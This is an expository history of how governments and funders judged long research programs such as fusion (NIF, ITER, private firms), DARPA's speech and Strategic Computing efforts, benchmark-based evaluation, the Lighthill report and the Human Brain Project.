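The US government had long funded laser fusion mainly from its nuclear weapons budget, because a laser shot reproduces some of the conditions inside a hydrogen bomb. After the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in the early 1990s, it needed other ways to check its aging stockpile and keep its weapons designers employed. Livermore proposed the National Ignition Facility (NIF) for this work. Annual funding for laser fusion rose from $177 million in 1995 to $508 million in 1999, about twice what Congress was spending on magnetic fusion.

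The laboratory expected to finish NIF in 2002 for $2.1 billion, but finished it in 2009 for about $4 billion. A national campaign to achieve ignition had until the end of September 2012. In 2011 Steven Koonin, the Energy Department's undersecretary for science, warned that ignition was "proving more elusive than hoped", and the campaign missed its deadline.

An energy project that had missed its ignition date would have been hard to defend. But weapons scientists could use NIF to test their computer models whether or not the fuel ignited, so the shots continued. Ignition came in December 2022, ten years late. NIF's supporters can fairly credit patience for that result, but the funder had kept paying mostly for the sake of weapons research. Energy research has made up only a small part of NIF's budget, and for years Congress added money for energy work against the department's wishes.

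### ITER

ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in southern France, also had a purpose besides energy. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev took up the idea in 1985 partly to ease the Cold War. The American Congress cut the domestic program in 1995 but favored ITER, writing that because of the cost, fusion "can only be realized through international collaboration". Three years later it withdrew from ITER, doubting both the tokamak and the other partners' willingness to pay. The United States rejoined in 2003.

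| Plan | Fusion power | Cost | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First design, 1997 | 1,500 megawatts, with ignition | $10 billion | 2008 |
| Smaller design, as construction began in 2006 | 500 megawatts, without ignition | $5 billion | 2016 |
| Current plan, from 2024 | 500 megawatts, without ignition | At least $22 billion | 2034, with tritium fuel in 2039 |

The $22 billion was the official figure IFP gave in July 2024, and the true cost is probably much higher. That month ITER's director, Pietro Barabaschi, presented the current schedule and estimated that it would add about €5 billion to the cost. The partners had cut the machine's power by two-thirds to halve its price, but the price of the smaller machine then rose more than fourfold.

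### Has fusion always been thirty years away?

In the 1970s, physicists joked that a fusion reactor was always 20 years away. Other versions say 30. The official American forecasts, most of which Rowberg collected, follow a different pattern:

| Made in | By | Milestone | Due | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Spitzer | Prototype reactor | About 1961 | 10 |
| 1967 | Atomic Energy Commission | Scientific feasibility | 1977 or 1978 | 10 to 11 |
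| 1971 | Atomic Energy Commission | Scientific feasibility | 1980 | 9 |
| 1976 | ERDA, third funding level | Demonstration reactor | 1998 | 22 |
| 1980 | Congress | Demonstration plant | About 2000 | 20 |
| 1984 | Department of Energy | Practical fusion power | 2024 to 2034 | 40 to 50 |
| 1990 | Department of Energy | Commercial fusion | 2025 | 35 |
| 2000 | Department of Energy | Demonstration reactor | By about 2050 | Up to 50 |

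If the joke were true, the target date would slip by one year every year. The date for the demonstration reactor slipped faster, from 1998 to as late as 2050 in 24 years. Some of the other changes in the table come from comparing different milestones, since showing that fusion is scientifically feasible is much easier than building a power station.

Advocates of fusion reply that the forecasts assumed budgets that never came. The 1976 plan supports them, because it stated that steady, low funding might never produce a reactor. American funding peaked in the 1980s and then fell below even that level. By 1990 the country had spent about $11 billion in 1990 dollars, while the 1976 estimate for the whole program was $36 billion. The absence of an American demonstration plant in 2000 therefore doesn't show that a prediction about physics failed.

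The claim that enough money would have produced a fusion reactor by 1998 can't be tested, because the program never received the larger budgets on which that date depended. The claim also treats the budget as independent of the program's progress. Rowberg thinks Congress's support began to fall in the late 1980s partly because members realized a power plant was still decades away. If so, the slipping dates caused some of the cuts that advocates use to explain them.

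Fusion machines that did get their funding also missed their targets. The Princeton tokamak cost $314 million, well above the $215 million that Congress first authorized. In 1983 the Energy Department expected it to reach breakeven in 1986. Budget cuts delayed some of its experiments, as Physics Today reported in 1984, but its builders had the machine they had asked for. When they ran it on tritium fuel in the 1990s, it fell well short of breakeven. The European tokamak JET, which had a different funder, also fell well short. NIF cost twice its original estimate and still missed its deadline by ten years.

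A lack of money explains why some machines were never built, but not why the finished ones did less than their designers expected. Dean, who chaired the group behind the 1976 plan, later wrote that plasma had proved much harder to contain than scientists first hoped. With more money, researchers would probably have come closer to a reactor, and they might also have learned sooner how hard plasma is to contain.

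### Private companies

Private investors have recently supplied some of the money that governments did not. By 2023 there were 43 fusion companies, which had raised a total of $6.2 billion, most of it within a few years. By mid-2025 their trade group, the Fusion Industry Association, counted 53 companies and about $9.8 billion raised. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has raised the most.

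Several of their dates have already passed. Commonwealth planned to start its SPARC tokamak in 2025 and now expects to do so in 2027. Helion, an American company whose machine fires two rings of plasma at each other, said in 2021 that it would show a net gain of electricity in 2024, but it did not. General Fusion, a Canadian company, missed its 2025 date for running a demonstration machine in England.

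These delays are short compared with ITER's, but the published results are far from breakeven. Wurzel and Hsu's 2025 update includes experiments in which General Fusion used explosives to compress a plasma. The density rose nearly 200-fold, but the temperature of the nuclei rose only from 600 to 629 electronvolts, and fusion power needs 10,000 or more. The plasma was losing heat faster than the compression could add it. Tokamak Energy, a British company, reached 9,600 electronvolts at the center of its machine, close to that threshold, but its triple product was still about 160 times too low for a realistic tokamak to break even.

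Most of these companies have published less than a government laboratory would, so outsiders may be underrating them, but their contracts are sometimes easier to judge than their physics. By 2024 Helion had raised $577 million, and investors had promised another $1.7 billion if it met performance targets. It has also agreed to supply Microsoft with electricity from 2028. If the targets are strict, Helion's investors can withhold money when it misses them, a condition that Congress never wrote into its fusion budgets.

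## What happened when funders gave AI research measurable targets?

In 1971 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded several laboratories to build computers that understood spoken sentences, and set numerical targets for them to meet by a deadline. One team met the targets in 1976, but the program still ended that year. In the 1980s the agency spent about $1 billion on a broader AI program with yearly milestones. The program produced a series of demonstrations but not the thinking machines the agency had promised. A simpler arrangement revived speech research. Every team took the same test, and a government laboratory scored it.

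### Pierce's letter

In 1969, three years after ALPAC's report, its chairman, John Pierce, criticized speech recognition in a letter to the Journal of the Acoustical Society of America. He argued that people hear only a small part of what others say and guess the rest. Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition*, retells Pierce's example of a noisy train, where a native English speaker can follow a conversation that a foreigner fluent in English cannot. Pierce concluded, much as Bar-Hillel had about translation, that a machine for typing whatever people said would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language.

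Pierce also complained that the researchers tried things out without proper experiments, and so had learned nothing basic, clear and certain. He thought they got their money because the subject was glamorous, writing that "to sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamor."

Bell Laboratories, where Pierce was an executive, stopped its own work on speech recognition. Furui writes that the lab resumed it a few years later, when an engineer named Itakura arrived from the Japanese telephone company NTT. The system that passed DARPA's test used Itakura's method of comparing sounds.

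The complaint about experiments was the stronger of the two. People use context to understand speech, but that doesn't show how much context a machine would need, which might depend on what the machine was for.

### A thousand words in five years

DARPA's first idea was far more ambitious than the program it funded. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975) record an account by Bill Woods of the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN). He said that Lawrence Roberts of DARPA asked a group of experts for a speech understanding system with a 10,000-word vocabulary that would work in real time, with noisy input and any number of speakers, within three years. They said they couldn't do it, but thought they had a good chance with five years and more reasonable objectives. They cut the vocabulary to 1,000 words, ruled out telephones and strong differences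 of dialect, and allowed the designers to restrict what a speaker could say.

Woods also described an early experiment relevant to Pierce's argument. Researchers tried to read speech from spectrograms, which are pictures of the frequencies in a sound. Working only from the picture, they got about 25 percent of the sounds wrong, even when they could name several possibilities. When they then used a computer to list the words that fitted their partial readings, and chose among them by grammar and meaning, they identified 96 percent of the words. Most of the mistakes were confusions of "a" with "the".

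Pierce was therefore right that sound alone is not enough. The readers supplied the grammar and meaning themselves, so the experiment could not show that a machine would do any better. The experts' solution was to shrink the language until a computer could hold all the grammar it needed.

*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, reprints the 1971 specification and compares it with the results. Harpy, built at Carnegie Mellon University, was the system that met the specification.

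| Specification, 1971 | Harpy, 1976 |
|---|---|
| Connected speech from many cooperative speakers of General American | 184 sentences from three men and two women |
| Quiet room, good microphone | Computer terminal room, microphone close to the mouth |
| Slight tuning for each speaker | 20 training sentences for each speaker |
| Slightly selected vocabulary of 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Highly artificial syntax and a highly constrained task | Requests for documents from a collection of computer science abstracts |
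| Less than 10 percent semantic error | 5 percent |
| A few times real time on a machine doing 100 million instructions a second | 28 million instructions for each second of speech |
| Demonstration in 1976, "with a moderate chance of success" | September 1976 |

The specification also called for "graceful interaction", without a number, and for users to need only natural adaptation.

"Semantic error" was a lenient but sensible standard. The Carnegie Mellon researchers counted a sentence as correct if it produced the right request to the database, even if the computer had misheard a word. Harpy needed only about a tenth of the computing that the specification allowed. But the 100-million-instruction machine was hypothetical, and the university's own computers were far slower.

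### How Harpy worked

Harpy's builders prepared every permitted sentence in advance. They began with a grammar that might allow sentences such as "please help me" and "please show us everything". A program turned this grammar into a network in which each path was one sentence. It then replaced each word with a smaller network of the ways people pronounce it, and adjusted the joins between words, because neighboring words change each other's sounds. The network for the document task had 15,000 points, each standing for one speech sound, and took 13 hours to compute.

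When someone spoke, Harpy cut the recording into short segments and worked through them from left to right:

1. It compared the next segment with every sound that could follow the paths it was still considering.
2. It added the result to each path's running score.
3. It dropped every path whose score was too far behind the best one.

At the end, Harpy chose the path with the best score. This method, *beam search*, slows down where the sound is ambiguous, because many paths have similar scores, and speeds up where one path is clearly ahead. It usually had to check only about 3 percent of the network.

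Harpy's builders had listed everything a speaker might say, so it didn't need a native speaker's knowledge. If someone said anything else, Harpy could at best find the permitted sentence that sounded closest. It therefore met the specification without refuting Pierce, who had argued about machines that could type any sentence and left open whether more limited uses might be worthwhile.

### What had the program shown?

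In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Raj Reddy, who led the Carnegie Mellon work, called the program one of the few cases in AI of a five-year prediction coming true on time and within budget. He was hardly neutral, but the specification supports his claim. The steering committee's summary, *Speech understanding systems* (1977), also concluded that the program had shown computers could be made to understand connected speech.

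Reddy also reported results that a buyer would have found less encouraging. When people read out strings of digits, a vocabulary of about ten words, Harpy got 2 percent of the words wrong. The error rate rose to 7 percent with a version that wasn't tuned to each speaker, and to as much as 11 percent over the telephone.

The other systems did much worse, but it is hard to know what to make of that:

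| System | Test sentences | Speakers | Average choice of next word | Semantic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 184 | 5 | 33 | 5% |
| Hearsay-II, Carnegie Mellon | 22 | 1 | 33 or 46 | 9% or 26% |
| HWIM, BBN | 124 | 3 | 196 | 56% |
| System Development Corporation | 54 | 1 | 105 | 76% |

The fourth column gives the average number of words that could come next under each system's grammar. BBN's system had to choose among six times as many words as Harpy, and the specification gave no credit for that. Erman and colleagues wrote that there was no agreed way to correct for such differences. They could compare Harpy with their own Hearsay-II because the two ran on the same task and test data, and Harpy was more accurate and faster. But the table doesn't show whether BBN built a worse system or took on a harder problem.

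In November 1975, ten months before Harpy's demonstration, Major David Carlstrom of DARPA told the workshop that the speech program would end in another year. He said that money was very tight and that the agency would probably find it hard to keep funding speech at the same level, though it wanted to keep the technology moving. These dates contradict both the frequent suggestion that DARPA saw Harpy's success and rejected it, and a popular story that DARPA canceled the work in 1974 because it felt cheated by a system that understood only certain forms of sentence. The program ended after its planned five years, and Harpy's result was not enough to bring about a successor.

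The agency may still have been disappointed, and the people who hoped to use the systems clearly wanted more. In December 1977 the Navy and NASA held a symposium on voice control (Breaux, Curran and Huff, 1977, *Voice Technology for Interactive Real-Time Command/Control Systems Application*). Commander Mike Curran opened it by saying that the aim was to learn from DARPA's systems what was still missing for practical applications, rather than to explain the systems in detail. He also reported that total government and industry spending on speech was rising even though DARPA's program had ended. More than a dozen agencies were supporting such work, though the money seemed to be moving from basic research to engineering.

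A team could meet the specification without building anything the armed forces could use. Roberts had originally asked for a system that could handle noisy input, any speaker and a large vocabulary, which is roughly what a pilot or a telephone caller would need. The experts removed those requirements to make the goal achievable, which was a reasonable way to start.

### Strategic Computing's yearly demonstrations

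DARPA took the opposite approach in its next big AI program, Strategic Computing (1983–1993), and named the uses first. The program was spurred partly by Japan's Fifth Generation project. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* describes it as a billion-dollar effort to advance "machine intelligence" by coordinating work on chips, computer designs and software. DARPA promised the Army a robotic vehicle, the Air Force a "pilot's associate" to advise its pilots, and the Navy battle management software.

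Robert Kahn, who directed DARPA's computing research, was reluctant to name applications because he thought nobody could know in advance what the research would make possible. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, also saw the work as uncertain, but believed the agency had to promise specific applications if it wanted a larger computing budget. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* says these promises were a large part of why Cooper succeeded in selling the program in Washington. The applications were also supposed to focus the research and show its value to military customers, according to the National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002).

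The Army's vehicle had the clearest schedule. The plan called for a harder demonstration every year:

- 1985: follow a road
- 1986: avoid obstacles on a road
- 1987: plan and drive a route across open desert
- 1988: find a way through a network of roads
- 1989: cross rougher desert using landmarks
- 1990: combine roads and open country

In May 1985 the vehicle, an eight-wheeled machine built by Martin Marietta, drove itself along about a kilometer of road near Denver at roughly walking pace. In later demonstrations it drove faster and farther.

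*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), the main history of the program, describes how fragile the vehicle's road-finding was. It relied on the road's color and brightness in a camera image. Shadows disrupted it, as did dirt that other vehicles had tracked onto the asphalt. In autumn, when the sun was lower, light glittering off pebbles in the road surface could disrupt it too.

An engineer with a vehicle demonstration due in November can prepare most quickly by adjusting the program for the demonstration road and the light at that time of year. Adopting a better vision method from a university might help more in the long run, but it could also break something a month before the demonstration. The yearly milestones were as precise as the 1971 speech specification, but Martin Marietta was testing its vehicle on ground it knew well. Distance and speed there were a proxy for what the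 Army wanted, a vehicle that could cope with places its builders had never seen.

DARPA gave up the vehicle project in the late 1980s, before the last of these demonstrations. Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing as a whole never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised, though it produced some remarkable technical successes. Its managers dropped the weaker parts and regrouped the stronger ones under a new name, high-performance computing, so the program's end was partly a redirection. The National Academies report credits the vehicle with the next major advance in driving outdoors without a human. Both judgments can be right, since the vehicle could improve on earlier robots and still be far from anything the Army could send into the field.

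### Everyone takes the same test

Strategic Computing also funded new speech research, and this time DARPA changed how it judged the results. At a workshop in March 1987, teams from Carnegie Mellon, BBN, MIT and other laboratories met staff of the National Bureau of Standards, later renamed NIST. Apart from progress reports, DARPA (1987) lists two subjects for special attention at the meeting: how to evaluate performance and what shared recordings the teams needed.

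This became known as *common task evaluation*, and most current AI benchmarks use some version of it. The statistician David Donoho describes its parts in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017). All the teams get the same public training examples and work on the same narrowly defined task. A referee then runs or scores their systems on examples the teams have not seen and reports the results automatically.

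For speech, the score was the *word error rate*. A program lines up the system's output with a correct transcript so that they differ as little as possible, and counts three kinds of mistake: substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I). It divides the total by the number of words in the transcript (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose the speaker says the ten-word sentence "the second ship will reach the port on Friday morning", and the system prints "the second ship reach the sport on a Friday morning". The system left out "will", replaced "port" with "sport" and added "a". Three errors in ten words is an error rate of 30 percent. A system that adds enough extra words can have an error rate above 100 percent.

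The method removed the main weaknesses of the earlier programs. Teams could no longer choose an easy grammar, as Harpy's builders had, or practice on the test road. Because all the teams were tested on the same recordings, their scores could be compared. The sponsor could also check every few months whether scores were improving, instead of waiting five years for one demonstration.

The linguist Mark Liberman thinks measurable targets are why speech research in America got its money back. According to his account, which Church relays in *Emerging trends*, a tribute to the DARPA manager Charles Wayne, Pierce's letter and ALPAC's report had left sponsors wary of "glamour and deceit". From about 1986, Wayne responded by having a neutral referee give the research a clear score. Liberman believes that no other sort of program could have been funded in the United States at the time. He may give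 Wayne too much credit, since the workshop record of March 1987 names a Commander Sears as head of the speech program. But his explanation makes sense, because an official who couldn't judge the science could still read a table of error rates.

Neither side liked the idea at first. Engineers who agreed with Pierce replied that you can't turn water into gasoline, no matter what you measure. Researchers complained that it was like being back in first grade. According to Liberman, the researchers soon changed their minds, and those who had objected to two tests a year began testing their own systems every hour.

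### Falling error rates

Liberman found that error rates on a common task generally fall by a fixed percentage each year until they level off, mostly through many small improvements. At 10 percent a year, for example, an error rate of 40 percent would drop to about 14 percent in ten years. No single year would look like a breakthrough, so an official who judged the field by its demonstrations might well have missed the progress.

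The approach that did best on these tests had begun in the 1970s. Before Harpy, James Baker at Carnegie Mellon had built Dragon, which treated speech as a chain of hidden states, each with a probability of leading to the next. Dragon was more accurate than the university's first system, but five to ten times slower. Harpy kept Dragon's network of states but left out the probabilities. In the 1980s researchers put them back and estimated them from large collections of recordings. *Speech Research at Carnegie Mellon* (Reddy, 1989) describes one result, Sphinx, as the first system to accurately recognize large-vocabulary continuous speech from any speaker. The team demonstrated it in 1987, eleven years after Harpy.

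The simpler design with more data did better on the shared tests, which Erman and colleagues had not expected. They thought Harpy's simple network would struggle with richer kinds of knowledge, and that their own Hearsay-II, in which many specialized programs shared hypotheses, would be the better model for future systems. That was a natural view for AI researchers around 1980.

As systems improved, the evaluators moved to harder material. *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark* charts the tests from 1988 to 2003, starting with sentences read aloud from a 1,000-word vocabulary and moving to newspaper text, spontaneous questions, broadcasts and telephone conversations. By the mid-1990s the best systems got about 7 percent of the words wrong when people read newspaper articles aloud, but about 43 percent in telephone conversations. Human listeners got about 1 percent and 4 percent wrong,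 respectively. By 2000 the systems' error rate on conversations was around 20 percent. In 2016 a Microsoft team reached 5.9 percent on a standard set of calls, the same as the professional transcribers it tested.

The human error rate on such calls was 4 percent in one comparison and nearly 6 percent in another, so "human level" was not an exact threshold. Still, machines had come close to doing what Pierce thought would take a native speaker's intelligence, at least for ordinary telephone calls. They did it with statistics from huge amounts of speech and text. That doesn't seem to be what Pierce meant by knowledge of a language, though someone defending him could call it that.

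Speech research produced good scores, but Speech Technology's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research* reports that DARPA's funding for it fell in the late 1990s. By then companies were selling dictation programs and telephone services, but speech recognizers still got a large share of the words wrong in ordinary conversation.

### What the score leaves out

Word error rate treats all words as equal. In the sentence about the ship, a system that prints "Sunday" instead of "Friday" and gets everything else right scores 10 percent, a third of the garbled version's rate. But a reader of the garbled version would probably work out what the speaker meant, while a reader of the "Sunday" version would expect the ship on the wrong day and have no reason to doubt it. Bar-Hillel had worried about this kind of fluent mistake in translation.

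The method also discourages teams from trying new approaches. Suppose the leading approach has an error rate of 15 percent after years of adjustment, and a new one starts at 20 percent. The new approach might have more room to improve, but its team will come last in the next evaluation. Liberman describes an improvement of one percent as a reason to open the champagne, so most teams will prefer to adjust what already works. A sponsor can allow for this by funding some work that it doesn't score, but it then has to judge that work another way.

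The larger difficulty is that the sponsor has to pick a task that a computer can score. *Transcription* turns speech into text, while *understanding* turns it into the right action, such as a correct answer. *Implications of an Early Experiment in Speech Understanding*, a 1989 Bell Laboratories paper, was right that these are different goals. It also called the uses of transcription alone "rather artificial" and said even those might be impossible without some understanding, but dictation software and automatic captions have since shown that plenty of people want transcription. DARPA's 1971 specification had measured whether the computer made the right request, which was closer to what a user would care about but much harder to compare across systems. Word error rate made systems easy to compare because it didn't measure whether the request was right.

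By speech engineers' rule of thumb, even a transcription system made two to four times as many errors when customers used it as it did in an evaluation.

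## What led funders to stop, continue or change the goal?

Technical results rarely determined whether a program kept its funding. DARPA ended its speech program even though the Harpy system had met the agency's targets, and the National Ignition Facility (NIF) continued after missing its ignition deadline. In the cases of a British report on artificial intelligence and a European plan to simulate the brain, decisions depended even more on the funder's judgment because neither field had an agreed test of success.

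### An outsider's report on British AI

In the early 1970s, Britain's two main AI research centers, at Edinburgh and Sussex, both wanted expensive American computers. The Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, worried that the field was not delivering on its promises, as Bushell recounts in *Brain boxes* (2025). Its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluid flow, to survey the field.

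Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report* reproduces Lighthill's report, dated July 1972 and published in 1973, along with several replies. Lighthill had no background in AI and presented it as a lay person's view after two months of reading and asking questions.

Lighthill was an outsider with no grants at stake, but he was less detached than this suggests. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the council had given him a preliminary steer. Agar also argues that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. The council had also received advice from a panel of computer professionals, which in 1972 recommended special encouragement for machine intelligence.

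Lighthill divided the field into three categories:

- *A, advanced automation*: machines that do particular jobs in place of people, such as reading print, translating or assembling products.
- *B, building robots*: programs and devices that imitate human abilities, such as stacking blocks by sight, without doing a useful job. Lighthill also called this the bridge between the other two.
- *C, computer-based research on the central nervous system*: models of brains and minds that researchers can compare with experimental data.

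Lighthill thought automation and brain research had clear aims and some respectable results, though fewer than people had hoped. He valued robot building mainly for what it contributed to those two areas, and found that it contributed little. Since only robot building connected the two, he doubted that AI was a single field.

The classification settled much of the argument in advance, because it had no category for researchers who wanted to know how anything, living or not, could solve problems. It may have come from Donald Michie, the head of machine intelligence at Edinburgh and the report's main target. Agar found that in 1964 Michie had drawn the field as a dumbbell, with computer science at one end, brain research at the other, and a question mark on the bridge between them.

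Lighthill compared AI research on automation with what industry had achieved through ordinary engineering. One automatic landing system for large aircraft used conventional control methods and had convinced regulators that its chance of failure was below one in ten million. Chess programs, after 25 years of work, played at the level of English county club members. Lighthill relied on the ALPAC report on machine translation, so an American committee's judgment about a few agencies' need for Russian articles became evidence against AI in general.

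### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill's main technical argument was that the number of possibilities a program must consider grows exponentially as it plans further ahead. A program with n choices at each step has nʳ possible plans for r steps.

Suppose a robot can choose from 10 actions at each step. It then has 10⁶ (a million) possible six-step plans and 10¹² (a trillion) twelve-step plans. A computer that checks a million plans a second needs one second for the six-step plans and eleven and a half days for the twelve-step ones. A computer ten times faster could check plans only one step longer in the same time. Doubling the number of actions to 20 gives the robot 64 million six-step plans, which take 64 times as much work to check.

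Programmers dealt with this using *heuristics*, rules of thumb for skipping unpromising choices. If a heuristic leaves two actions worth trying at each step, there are only 4,096 (2¹²) possible plans of twelve steps. Lighthill agreed that heuristics worked, but people had to supply them from their own experience of each problem, so he credited the intelligence to those people. He concluded that a general-purpose program was "as remote as ever".

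In one of the replies, Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, called this the only serious argument against the basic research. He said that AI researchers had known about the problem for years. They were studying how programs could use heuristics, and hoped that programs would one day devise their own.

The arithmetic rules out blind search, which few researchers were still proposing, but it can't be used to predict how good heuristics might become. To judge that, Lighthill had only the field's record, which was reasonable evidence about the next few years but much weaker about the next few decades.

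### The debate and the replies

In June 1973 the BBC filmed a debate at the Royal Institution in London. The program listing, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, names three other speakers: Michie, John McCarthy of Stanford, and Richard Gregory, a psychologist who had left Edinburgh for Bristol.

In *Outline of Debate Presentation*, McCarthy (1973) defined AI as the study of intellectual mechanisms, independently of their applications and of how people or animals carry them out. He complained that Lighthill had not mentioned this view, even to reject it.

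McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* gives an example from chess. Lighthill thought a chess program's skill lay in the formula it used to score positions. The first chess programmers had thought so too, but experiments had since shown that choosing which moves to examine mattered more. The research had therefore taught people something about problem solving, although it served neither industry nor brain science.

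Michie objected that Lighthill had not consulted the leading American researchers, even though the United States supported at least twenty times as much work as Britain. He compared robots to wind tunnels, which are used to test the theory of aerodynamics. He argued that this theory, rather than the building of wind tunnels, connects aircraft design with the study of birds. But he admitted that the equivalent theory of intelligence was at a primitive stage. He wanted researchers to choose their own problems, and the council to judge them by their contributions to computer programming.

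Even the field's defenders gave the council reasons for caution. Sutherland wrote that much of the British work was about seven years behind the best American laboratories, and that spending £1 million on it at once would not be worthwhile. He suggested backing a few able people for five to seven years instead. McCarthy complained about papers that announced a computer had done something new without explaining how. He also did not see "how to set a date by which this problem must be solved" for master-level chess, which left the council with no way to tell slow progress from none.

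Funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly after the Lighthill report, according to Bushell. Chilton Computing describes a loss of confidence that lasted almost a decade, until planning began for the Alvey Programme, Britain's answer to the Fifth Generation project. Neither gives a figure for the cut. In *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Bundy (2019), then a young researcher at Edinburgh, remembers a drastic reduction and also blames Lighthill's report for cuts around the world. The worldwide claim seems too strong, since DARPA's speech program ran for its planned five years.

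The report also arrived while Michie's department was arguing over administration and access to computers. The university had considered splitting the department, and one of the department's senior members, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, publicly sided with Lighthill. In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill maintained that the reorganization after his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish while Michie "moved to the sidelines". He had reason to see it that way, but the council's decision was evidently partly about the people involved as well as the robotics research.

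### The Human Brain Project

The European Union launched the Human Brain Project in 2013 as one of two long-term research programs meant to boost industry. Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014) puts the planned cost at €1.19 billion. The project's founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, said it would be able to simulate the human brain, cell by cell, within a decade. The simulation would have tens of billions of nerve cells and tens of trillions of connections.

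Those numbers give only the simulation's size, though they make the goal sound precise. A simulation could have a unit for every cell and still behave nothing like a brain. To test it, researchers would have had to agree on what it should do, such as recognize a face or form a memory, and how closely its performance should match a person's. David Hansel, a Paris neuroscientist who was not involved, later complained that the project had no list of sensible questions and that its goal was basically "to understand the brain".

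*Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, a *Nature* article reprinted in *Scientific American*, also quotes Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist. He doubted that the project would have been funded without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". DARPA's director had reasoned similarly when he promised the armed forces robots and electronic copilots.

In 2014 Markram and the two other members of the executive committee cut much of the Human Brain Project's cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains produce thought and perception. Eighteen laboratories left. *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014), which 154 scientists sent on July 7, said the project was "not on course" and blamed its narrow approach and its management. The scientists asked the Commission for a transparent review. If it could not provide one, they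 wanted it to spend the money on broader neuroscience, preferably through grants to individual researchers. If it did neither, they would not apply for the project's partner grants.

Many of the signers could expect to compete for those individual grants, so they were not neutral. But their threat mattered more than an ordinary complaint because about half of the planned €100 million a year was for partner projects, which needed willing neuroscientists.

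The Commission replied eleven days later that it was confident the objections would be satisfied, according to European Sources Online's *EC 'confident' in human brain project*. In October the project's board of directors started a mediation under Wolfgang Marquardt, according to its slides in FLAG-ERA's *Human Brain Project Board Of funders* (2015). The critics might have expected little from Marquardt, because he came from the Jülich research center, where the project's later scientific director also worked.

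However, the mediators largely agreed with them. According to Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015), the mediators criticized the concentration of power in a few leaders and wanted the simulation broken into smaller pieces and cognitive neuroscience restored to the project. Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project* (2015) reports that the board had already voted on February 26, 2015, to disband the executive committee.

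The mediators' report also described funding problems. Research Professional News lists reduced EU funding, a widening set of scientific goals, and national agencies reluctant to become partners.

The project then concentrated on shared tools. In 2016 it opened six computing platforms, which it later began to combine into EBRAINS, an online collection of brain data and simulation software. The project ended in September 2023. It had been promised €1 billion and received €607 million, €406 million of it from the EU.

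The Human Brain Project had not simulated a whole human brain. One of its most detailed maps, of part of the hippocampus, contains about 5 million nerve cells, or roughly one for every 17,000 in the brain. Yves Frégnac, a member of the project, summed up its science as "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." But the project had mapped about 200 brain regions and started a trial with 356 patients to test whether personal brain models can improve epilepsy surgery.

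### The cases side by side

| Case | Main measure | Who judged | What triggered the decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, United States | Cost, speed and quality of translations | ALPAC | Its 1966 report, after some agencies had left | Mostly cancellation |
| Basic AI research, Britain | Past results against past predictions | Lighthill, then the research council | Requests for costly computers, then his 1973 report | Mostly cancellation |
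| Speech understanding, 1971 to 1976 | Errors on a limited task | DARPA and a steering committee | End of the planned term, with money tight | Expiry |
| Fifth Generation, Japan | Inferences per second | Invited scientists and a ministry working group | End of the extended term | Expiry |
| Strategic Computing, United States | Yearly demonstrations | DARPA managers | Uneven results and a new emphasis on fast computers | Cancellation of weak parts, redirection of strong ones |
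| Magnetic fusion, United States | Triple product | Congress and the Department of Energy | Easing of the energy crisis, then deficit cuts | Redirection to science |
| Livermore's mirror machine | None, since it never ran | Department of Energy | Deficit cuts | Cancellation |
| National Ignition Facility | Fusion energy released | Department of Energy and Congress | Missed deadline in 2012 | Continued for weapons research |
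| Human Brain Project, EU | Progress reviews, tools and publications | Commission reviewers and mediators | Open letter and threatened boycott | Redirection, then expiry |

Poor technical results could explain the funders' decisions about machine translation, the British robot work and DARPA's vehicle. They don't explain the decisions about the speech program, or about magnetic fusion, which lost a third of its budget at about the time it set its record. The mirror machine had no results for funders to judge. The Human Brain Project changed course within two years, long before its simulation was due.

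Funders cut machine translation because there was no pressing need for it. ALPAC found that there were more translators than work for them. A less pressing need also helps explain why American fusion policy changed after the energy crisis eased. But a lack of need doesn't explain every case. Lighthill himself saw great economic incentives for machines that could translate or recognize speech, and the scientists who attacked the Human Brain Project agreed that brain research deserved a large public investment.

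A cheaper alternative also counted heavily against machine translation, and Lighthill used the same argument when he praised conventional landing systems. But cheaper alternatives can't fully explain funders' decisions, because governments paid for fusion machines that produced no electricity for decades while coal and gas plants produced it. In Japan, the computer industry had moved away from ICOT's special machines by 1992, but MITI had still paid for an extra year. Funders will keep paying for research despite a cheaper alternative if they expect that alternative to run out, or if they want something else from the research.

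Politics often explains the timing of funders' decisions. Efforts to reduce the deficit led the government to cancel the mirror machine and to cut the 1996 fusion budget, and the Human Brain Project's critics succeeded partly because they could organize a boycott. But the Air Force and the CIA cut their spending on machine translation without any obvious change in government policy, and NIF survived several changes of president. Politics is also easy to overuse as an explanation, because a historian can find a budget dispute in almost any year.

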